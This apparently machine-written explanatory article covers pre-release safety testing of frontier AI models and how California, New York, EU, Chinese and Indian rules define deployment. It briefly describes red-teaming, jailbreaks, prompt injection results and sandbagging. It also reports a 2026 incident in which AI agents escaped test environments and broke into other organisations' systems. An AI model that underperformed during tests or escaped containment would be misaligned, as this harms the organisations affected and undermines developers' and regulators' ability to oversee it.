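# Safety testing duties before AI models are released, including beta and early-access versions

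## Kinds of AI release and kinds of testing duty

Pre-release safety testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards before people outside its developer can use it. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides when to release it. Large developers already do some such testing. Legislators and researchers disagree about how much the law should require, and whether a legal duty should cover trial versions as well as finished products. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

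### How developers build and test a model

A language model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights until it predicts the next word fragment well. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant, because it is as likely to continue a question with more questions as to answer it. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of good answers, on tasks with checkable results, and on people's ratings of its replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training also teaches the model to refuse some requests. The developer then adds filters and monitoring software around the model. Nobody programs the model's abilities line by line, so the developer has to find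 out by experiment what it can do.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of virology problems or a simulated company network to break into. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties such tests to capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra precautions, and sets out procedures for detecting when a model reaches them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. In red-teaming, which is less structured, testers try to make the model misbehave by any means they can think of, and they produce a collection of failures more than a score. Testers can do either kind of work with the safeguards off,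 to measure the model's full ability, or on, to see what an ordinary user could get out of it.

The developer reports the results in a system card, which Google calls a model card. These reports vary widely in depth. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long and covers outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) and the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose during a test. Google DeepMind's card for a smaller model, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, refers readers to an older model's card for known limitations.

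### The steps by which a model reaches users

A model usually reaches the public by stages.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer learns | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own software | Whether the model does useful work, and its most obvious faults | The developer; outsiders too, if an insider misuses the model or someone steals it |
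| Outside testing | Specialist firms and government institutes | What experts can make the model do | Few people, provided the test environment is sealed |
| Early-access release | Selected customers or partners | How the model copes with real work, and where safeguards obstruct it | Those users and the people their work affects |
| Beta release | Sometimes a few people, often anyone | Faults that show up only across many users and tasks | The public |
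| Stealth release | Visitors to a public site, who do not know whose model it is | How people rate its answers against rivals' | The public, with no known company to complain to |
| General availability | Any customer | Rare failures and organised misuse | The public, including people who never use the model |

The length of the first step, internal use, varies. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put OpenAI's internal use of GPT-4 at roughly six months, and Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview at six weeks or more before its announcement in April 2026. For GPT-5, the known figure is the three weeks that METR, an independent evaluator, had with the model before its public release, though OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. Internal use is risky because staff may work with "helpful-only" versions that lack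 the usual safety filters, and the model may have access to the company's code and training systems. Delaney and colleagues also expect some companies to hold back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors. A testing duty that begins only at public release would not cover such models.

Early access can be tightly controlled. Google runs background checks on applicants to its scheme for cybersecurity organisations, forbids them to share or resell access, and makes them track which employees use the model, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) argues that defence needs a special effort because AI agents are becoming able to find software vulnerabilities faster than defenders can fix them. Early access gives defenders more time to patch.

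A beta label is a poor guide to how many people are exposed to a model, since "preview" and "experimental" can describe a model that anyone may try. Some models also never get a full release. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model.

Stealth releases typically take place on comparison sites, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Publishing a system card in the developer's name would reveal who made the model, so a rule requiring a public report with every release would either end stealth releases or require an exception for them.

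### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google took its Gemini 4 Carbon model through several of these steps within two weeks in autumn 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced it on 28 October as Google's strongest model. Staff were already using it in Antigravity, the company's coding tool, but outside Google only selected cybersecurity defenders had access. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it first on its Intelligence Index with 59 points, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 50 for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after gathering feedback and working on the guardrails, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026).

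That release came on 10 November, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) noted that a specialised version with fewer guardrails stayed inside the Fairwind scheme. Versions of one model can therefore be at two different release steps at the same time, with different safeguards at each.

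Google released little safety information at the October launch and no technical report. It did give some results from its own tests, which *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) collects. Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as its predecessor, Argon, and high-severity misalignment alerts in Google's internal coding environments fell by almost 80%. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, no attack succeeded against Carbon, while 0.7% succeeded against Argon. These results are encouraging, but most of them compare Carbon with Argon, and an outsider cannot tell from them whether Carbon had reached any of Google's own danger thresholds.

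Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, with entries up to 5 November, listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon, although the first outsiders were due to get access more than a week earlier. Google DeepMind's later list of Gemini 4 announcements includes a separate post on Argon's safety but none on Carbon's. Neither list rules out a card issued with the general release. Google said that Carbon was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of unreleased models, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a summary of the announcement by the software directory TrustList. Officials may therefore have known much more about Carbon than the public did.

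### Five duties

"Mandatory safety testing" can refer to any of five obligations, and a developer can meet one of them while failing the rest.

- **A duty to test** obliges the developer to examine the model before some event, such as its first use by outsiders. It leaves open who sees the results and what happens if they are bad.
- **A duty to publish** obliges the developer to disclose its methods or results. It can exist without any standard for the tests themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers describe how they manage risk and then follow their own plan, but, as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither law sets a minimum standard for that plan.
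- **A duty to give a government access** lets official testers examine the model for themselves. In the United States developers have accepted this voluntarily; Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* reported one such agreement. Access alone gives officials no power to stop a release.
- **A duty to obtain approval** supplies that power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls it "release gate regulation" and treats it as the last stage of a progression. Companies first share their own test results, independent bodies then run tests too, and eventually a regulator decides whether a high-risk model may go out. A regulator who is not satisfied could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.
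- **A duty to pay for harm**, which lawyers call liability, operates after the event. It orders no test, though a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for faults first. That reason weakens where victims cannot trace the harm to a model, or where the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

### From pledges to statutes

The first commitments were voluntary. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available, including the safety evaluations conducted and the results of adversarial testing (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, "including before deploying". They also promised to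 be transparent with the public, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They agreed to share information too sensitive to publish with their home governments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a weakness in these promises. Google launched the model in late March 2025 as its most capable yet, with no model card. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested it before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The model was still officially a preview when a card appeared. In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing or had finished and was withholding the results until the model reached all users. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said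 it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

British lawmakers later accused Google of a breach of trust. Google replied, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. If so, Google could claim to have met a duty to test. Whether it broke its promise to publish depended largely on whether a preview counts as a release, which no court or regulator was responsible for deciding.

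Legislation developed alongside the pledges. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting on the largest training runs, those above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their risks, and a code of practice sets out how signatories can comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed, with nearly identical wording. Both also cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which a narrow reading of "release" would exclude. These statutes turned parts of the earlier pledges into law, but each has its own definition of the event that triggers its duties.

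### The disagreement

On one view, no one outside the developer should have access to an untested model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made this argument to Nolan and Kahn by comparing models to cars and planes, which no one would rush to market before settling safety questions. The comparison is strongest when a model could harm people who never chose to use it, or when a later fix could not undo the harm. It is a weaker guide to how to test models, because an aircraft has a known job and engineers can load a wing until it breaks, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test against.

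The opposing view starts from that difficulty and holds that developers discover many of a model's faults through contact with users, who make more requests than any test team could produce, including some that no team thought of. Google followed this reasoning when it planned to release Carbon to a small group, change the guardrails, and then release it to everyone. Belfield agrees that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after deployment, but regards waiting to find out as untenable where the undiscovered ability could cause serious harm.

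People disagree about how much testing must come before the first outsider gets access, and about whether a few hundred vetted users are part of the testing or already the public. Few on either side defend releasing a model with no tests, or believe that tests catch everything. Besides losing developers sales, a delayed release can delay their supply of training data, because early users' conversations can be used for training. Outsiders can hardly judge how much this matters in the case of Google, which scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* for disclosing which of its products supply usage data for building its models.

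## Which releases count as deployment in law

Under the main laws on frontier models, a developer in California or New York must publish a report on a model when deploying it, while in the European Union most duties begin when the developer places the model on the market. Whether a limited release counts depends on how the laws define those two events, because they do not sort releases into betas, previews and finished products.

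### California: access for a third party

Under section 22757.11(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment.

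Under the general rule, making a model available to even one outside user counts as deployment, even if the model is unfinished, not public or free. A developer that lends its model to a single customer for a week has deployed it unless the exception applies. Most disputes about limited releases in California will therefore be about the exception.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If the exception covers a preview, however, the developer does not have to publish a report until a later release, by which time outsiders may have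 used the model for months.

The California Legislature defined twelve terms in this part of the law, but not "primary purpose". It set no limit on how many outsiders may take part in an evaluation or how long one may last. It also did not say whose purpose counts, which matters when a developer opens a preview to find faults but its customers join to get work done. The more natural reading is that the developer's purpose counts, because the developer makes the model available. A court would probably check the developer's description of its purpose against the contracts, the price, the instructions to users and what the developer did with their feedback before accepting it.

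### New York: the same words, with a regulator to interpret them

New York first passed a wider definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, counted a developer as deploying a frontier model if it used the model or made it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". The act made exceptions for training, development and evaluation, without requiring any of these to be the primary purpose. The exceptions also covered using one frontier model to evaluate another. The definition mattered more than in California because the act barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

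Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the bill with a text nearly identical to California's, and that legislators won back a few stronger provisions. They did not win back the wider definition of deployment, and the amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition word for word, including the exception. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

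New York can clarify the exception more easily than California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the act, while California's responsible agency has no power that broad. The department could, for example, decide how many outside users an evaluation may have before it counts as a deployment. Developers in California may have to wait for a court to decide this.

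The New York State Senate also added a filing duty that does not depend on deployment. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so it cannot postpone filing by calling a release an evaluation. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts but not test results, which makes it more a register of developers than a safety check.

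### The European Union: first supply on the market

The EU's AI Act uses terms from product law. A developer, which the Act calls a "provider", places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", and both free and paid releases can qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change these definitions, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

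This definition has no equivalent of California's primary purpose test, so a company that releases a model mainly to learn from its users can still be supplying it commercially. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a model as entering the market when it first becomes available in the Union by any route. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples include an API (a connection that lets customers' software call the model), a cloud service, a phone app, a chatbot on a website and a copy on a customer's own computers. A preview that anyone can open in a browser fits the website example as well as a finished chatbot does.

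The word "first" matters because the European Commission treats a model as the same model even if its developer keeps changing it. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life as starting with its main training run and including everything the same developer later does to it, even after it reaches the market. So if a preview counts as market entry, the general release some months later is not a second entry. A model can also be on the market while its developer is still working on it, which weakens any argument that a preview is exempt because it is unfinished.

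Developers sometimes benefit if a preview counts as placing a model on the market. Those that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, while developers of later models had to comply at once. A developer that released a preview before the cut-off and the full version after it would therefore have until 2027 if the preview counted.

The Commission's Blue Guide (2022), a general handbook on EU product rules, makes a narrow exception for testing. A manufacturer does not place a product on the market by handing over a pre-production unit for testing or validation while the unit is still at the manufacturing stage. Free samples and trial versions get no similar exception, since supply in a business context counts with or without payment. The exception fits a model given to contracted testers. It is hard to extend to a public preview, because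 developers keep training models that are already on sale and could call almost any of them unfinished.

Neither the Blue Guide nor the European Commission's guidelines on AI models bind a court. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the AI guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

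### European exemptions for testing and research

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Otherwise, developers could hardly test a model for compliance with the Act before the Act applied to them. Recital 25, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, also applies the exemption to "product-oriented" work, so a company may rely on it for a model it intends to sell.

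The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which is a large gap. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An AI system is the product built around a model, such as a chatbot. A developer can run such a trial without placing the system on the market, but only if the trial meets the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which a public authority supervises the trial, and Article 60 covers trials of high-risk systems outside a sandbox.

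These rules suit a hiring tool or a medical device better than a preview of a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose to test. A developer that opens a preview to the public without meeting the conditions loses a special protection, and whether it has placed the model on the market then depends on the ordinary definition of that term.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption still applies after a model enters the market, so a university could keep sharing an experimental model with other laboratories. A company previewing a future product could not use it, because the preview would also serve a commercial purpose.

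According to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer has some duties before release. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, which it may learn before training is complete. It must also assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout the model's life, starting with the main training run. These duties are hard to reconcile with Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model any model used for research, development or prototyping before market entry. On a literal reading, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so the developer has nothing to notify.

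One possible reconciliation is that the early duties bind only developers who intend to release the model. They would have to notify the Commission and begin their risk assessment during training, while a laboratory that never released anything would have to do neither. This reading would make sense of the guidelines, but it depends on the developer's intention, which Article 3(63) does not mention.

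### The dispute over the 2026 test incidents

The limits of the testing exemption became a practical question in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. At that point the Commission had not announced any finding against either company.

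Some lawyers make a reasonable case that the research exemption still applies when a company testing a model in a simulation connects the simulation to the internet by mistake. Article 2(8) exempts "any" testing before market entry, whether or not the test goes well. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing outside a simulated environment. The exclusion therefore may not apply to a company that built a simulation and did not set out to test in the real world.

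The opposing case is at least as strong. A regulator could reply that the conditions were real whatever the company intended, because the agents entered systems belonging to real organisations. Article 2(8) also protects only work done before market entry. If a version of the model was already on sale, the exemption would have expired before the test began under the Commission's view that all versions are one model. The article also requires exempt testing to comply with other EU law, including any rules on computer intrusion.

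Much therefore depends on whether the company had already released a version of the tested model in Europe. The case for exemption is clearest for an unreleased model tested in a sealed simulation. It is much weaker for a model that European customers were already using, because the developer's duty to assess its risks continues after release.

### China and India

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public, so the measures do not cover internal tools and closed tests.

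An invitation-only trial is harder to classify, because the measures do not define "the public". A trial that admits anyone who joins a waiting list looks public, unlike one limited to thirty business partners. Baidu offered its chatbot Ernie Bot by invitation from March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, two weeks after the measures took effect, once regulators had cleared it. An invitation stage lets a developer learn from users while it waits for approval to launch publicly, but a developer that invites very large numbers of people risks losing the exclusion.

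India briefly had a policy aimed specifically at unfinished models. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India. A replacement advisory on 15 March dropped the permission requirement but still told platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

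Under the first Indian advisory, evidence that a developer was still evaluating a model would have created a duty, whereas in California the same evidence may exempt the developer from one. A developer could therefore have reduced its exposure to regulation in India by removing a beta label, without doing any more testing.

### Four releases under the California and EU definitions

The table shows how the definitions apply to four common kinds of release, assuming the model exceeds the computing thresholds and no earlier version is on the market.

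| Release | California, and New York from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays outside specialists to test a model | Not deployment | Exempt testing, unless it takes place in real-world conditions |
| Forty companies try a preview in their own work | Probably deployment | Probably market entry, if any of them can use it in the Union |
| Anyone may use a free "experimental" model, and the developer collects feedback | Almost certainly deployment | Market entry |
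| An anonymous model on a public site logs every prompt | Undecided | Probably market entry, with a complication over the developer's name |

Giving a model to paid testers is clearly not deployment under California's exception, because they receive it in order to evaluate it. In Europe, their work is pre-market testing, and the Blue Guide's allowance for pre-production units supports the same conclusion. The answer could change if the testers used the model on live systems or members of the public.

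When forty companies have access, what they do with the model matters more than how many they are. If they put it to work on their own software, contracts or customers, they are using it in the ordinary sense, and their reports to the developer are a by-product. The developer has a better claim to the exception if it sets the companies a test plan, limits the trial to a few weeks and forbids them to rely on the results. Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in October 2026 served both purposes, since the defenders were to use the model in their work while Google gathered feedback for the wider launch. If Carbon was above California's threshold and the defenders' work was the main purpose, Google had to publish its transparency report in October, not at the general release in November.

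A preview offered to forty American companies with no users in the EU does not place a model on the EU market. A developer can therefore delay the EU duties that begin with market entry by holding its preview elsewhere, but it will then learn nothing from European users.

A free model open to everyone is close to a typical case under both definitions. Neither law requires payment, and millions of people using a model for their own tasks do not become evaluators just because they can send feedback. The March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was roughly this kind of release, but it came before California's law existed and before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied.

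The anonymous model is the hardest case in California, because the developer has a serious argument on both halves of the exception. Visitors to a comparison site evaluate the model by voting on its answers, and the developer may use the logged prompts to develop it further. The developer earns no money from the release and gains no publicity under its own name. If a court accepted this argument, a model that any member of the public could use would be exempt from the reporting duty, while a preview for forty vetted companies would not. That would be an odd result for a safety law, and it would arise because the exception depends on the purpose of a release, regardless of how many people it exposes to the model.

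An anonymous developer has a weaker claim to exemption in Europe, because testing by members of the public, with prompts from their own lives, resembles testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act does not cover. The European Commission's page of definitions describes a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark", so a developer that uses a false name could argue that it has not yet done so. The Act's wording does not settle the question, but a court would have good reason to reject this argument, since any company could otherwise avoid the Act by hiding its identity.

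### When a release serves users and gathers training data

Many limited releases have two purposes from the start. Suppose that a developer opens a preview to a million people and trains on one conversation in a hundred. Nearly all the activity is ordinary use, but the developer might have opened the preview before the product was ready mainly to get the ten thousand or more training conversations. California's definition does not specify whether to judge the release by the volume of activity or by the developer's reason for opening it early.

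"Developing" can plausibly be read in two ways. The wide reading includes collecting conversations for further training. The California Legislature gave this reading some support when it counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the computing power used to train a frontier model, since that treats them as part of making the model. The narrow reading covers only work in which the outsider knowingly takes part, such as rating answers as a contractor or helping to adapt the model as a partner.

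The narrow reading better fits the law's purpose. In its findings, the legislature stresses public access to information about what frontier models can do. Under the wide reading, a developer could avoid publishing anything by keeping its training pipeline running. Even a finished product might qualify, since many developers train on users' conversations after general availability. The word "primary" rules out the most extreme versions of this argument, but it helps little when a preview benefits both the developer and its users.

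The exception also covers only developing or evaluating "the frontier model", meaning the one that outsiders receive. A developer that uses a preview to gather data for its next model is arguably developing a different model. New York's first version would have allowed the evaluation of "other frontier models", so its drafters evidently saw the difference, but the current text in both states omits those words. The omission could matter a lot in practice, because conversations from a preview may arrive too late to help develop any model but the next one.

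This question does not arise in the EU, because a commercial release remains commercial even if the developer also trains on the results. The uncertainty there comes earlier, over when contracted testing becomes supply on the market. A developer whose release serves both purposes would be unwise to rely on an exemption in either California or the EU. If it publishes the Californian report with the preview, it gives up some secrecy but removes the legal risk, and the law allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

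### Models below the computing thresholds

These definitions matter only for models large enough to be covered. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each word fragment of training text. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or roughly 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is almost exactly the threshold. Developers rarely publish these figures, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a preview is covered.

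The EU's thresholds are lower. The European Commission uses 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> has the high-impact capabilities that bring the strictest duties, including evaluation. A public preview of a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would trigger those duties in the EU but none in California. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold as subject to those duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which the two states' definitions don't allow.

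Small models with strong abilities are the main gap in the American laws. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one, and the small model may need far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of its own. The first version of the New York State Senate's act covered a distilled model if it cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended act dropped this provision. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models less advanced than the leading ones may one day pose catastrophic risks and may then need further legislation.

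A model can also cross the compute threshold during a trial, because both states add later training to the original total. If a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model before a preview and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train it further afterwards, the laws cover only the improved version. People who used the preview, and whose conversations may have supplied part of the further training, would have had no transparency report to read.

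### Internal use

Under California law, a developer does not deploy a model by letting its own staff use it, because they are not a third party. However, a large developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's amended act has similar duties, but its regulator must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. The European Commission counts internal use as market entry if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect people's rights in the Union. The EU AI Act may apply more broadly, according to a memorandum summarised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. On its reading, the Act may apply once a developer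 puts an AI system to work internally or someone in the Union uses its output. If that is correct, a developer could come under the Act by letting European staff use the output of an unreleased system.

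## What developers must test before a release

Once a release triggers a legal duty, what a developer must do depends on where it releases the model. The EU has a detailed procedure for testing the most capable models but leaves each developer to set its own danger thresholds. California requires no particular test. China has question banks with fixed pass marks, mostly to check the content of a chatbot's answers.

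### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to do this. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

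A signatory first writes a framework that sets out its danger thresholds, the safeguards it would need at each one, and its forecast of when its models will pass the next threshold. During development, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training or when it widens user access. It must complete a full assessment before the model reaches the market.

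The full assessment starts with a list of risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and uses them to help decide what to test.

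The evaluations must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody predicted. The Code sets three standards of rigour. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting, which requires enough trials and no test questions in the training data. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. It is reproducible if others can run it and get a consistent result. The developer uses the results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be anything from a probability range with a cost in euros to the word "moderate".

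Much of the work goes into elicitation, or drawing out everything the model can do. A model may score low only because the testers gave up early, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must apply at least as much skill as the people who might misuse the model, and give it the tools it would have in a real product. They can also allow it more computing time, improve its instructions or train it further on the task.

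Repeated attempts can also change a result a lot. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives an example from weapons-related tests, pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in 20% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can retry freely has a probability of 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%, of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

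The developer must also try to break its own safeguards, to the extent that its case for release depends on them. Its testers need relevant expertise, enough computing power, enough time and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

Independent outsiders must also run evaluations, with adequate time and access. The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of these tests without the outsiders' express permission. One of the two exceptions to the duty to involve outsiders applies if the developer searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra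 uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. This lets developers avoid repeating work on a smaller version of a tested model. However, a model already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the full assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

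### Thresholds, the decision and the report

The developer then compares its findings with the thresholds in its framework. The thresholds must be measurable, and for each risk at least one must lie above the model's current level. The developer must leave a safety margin in case testing does not draw out the model's full abilities, those abilities later grow, or safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

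The developer writes this decision rule, applies it and judges the result. The Code does not specify how much help with a biological weapon would be too much. The developer reports its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, but does not need the Office's approval before release.

The report must justify the decision and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check whether a score means what the developer claims. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public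 gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Step | Deadline in the Code |
|---|---|
| Approve the framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before market entry |
| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of approving it |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before market entry |
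| Send the model report to the AI Office | By market entry, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report, if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith |
| Send a first report on a serious incident | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

With the 15-day extension, a model could be in public use for three weeks before officials saw the full test results. In the meantime, the interim report would give them the reasons for release.

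### California: a framework of the developer's own

California's SB 53 covers many of the same topics but does not prescribe a test. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies, reduces and governs catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists cybersecurity, governance and the use of recognised standards among the required topics. The developer must also describe its thresholds and its use of outside evaluators. If it does not follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

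The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* that the state gave up "prescriptive engineering mandates" in return for disclosure and accountability. A developer's legal duty to test is only as demanding as the testing it promises. But the law does discourage vague promises, because rivals, journalists and customers can read a developer's framework and compare it with others.

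A company must publish the transparency report on each model "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to read the report and object before the release.

The two systems can reinforce each other. If a company includes the EU Code's procedures in the framework it publishes for California, the state's attorney general could hold the company to those procedures, even though the Code is voluntary in Europe. In *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law firm Steptoe advises companies to consider the two systems together, and Anthropic has written a single Frontier Compliance Framework for both.

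### China: question banks and pass marks

China requires a security assessment for public generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Its test is much more specific than those in either Western system. The method comes from TC260-003, a technical document issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The developer, or a firm it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks.

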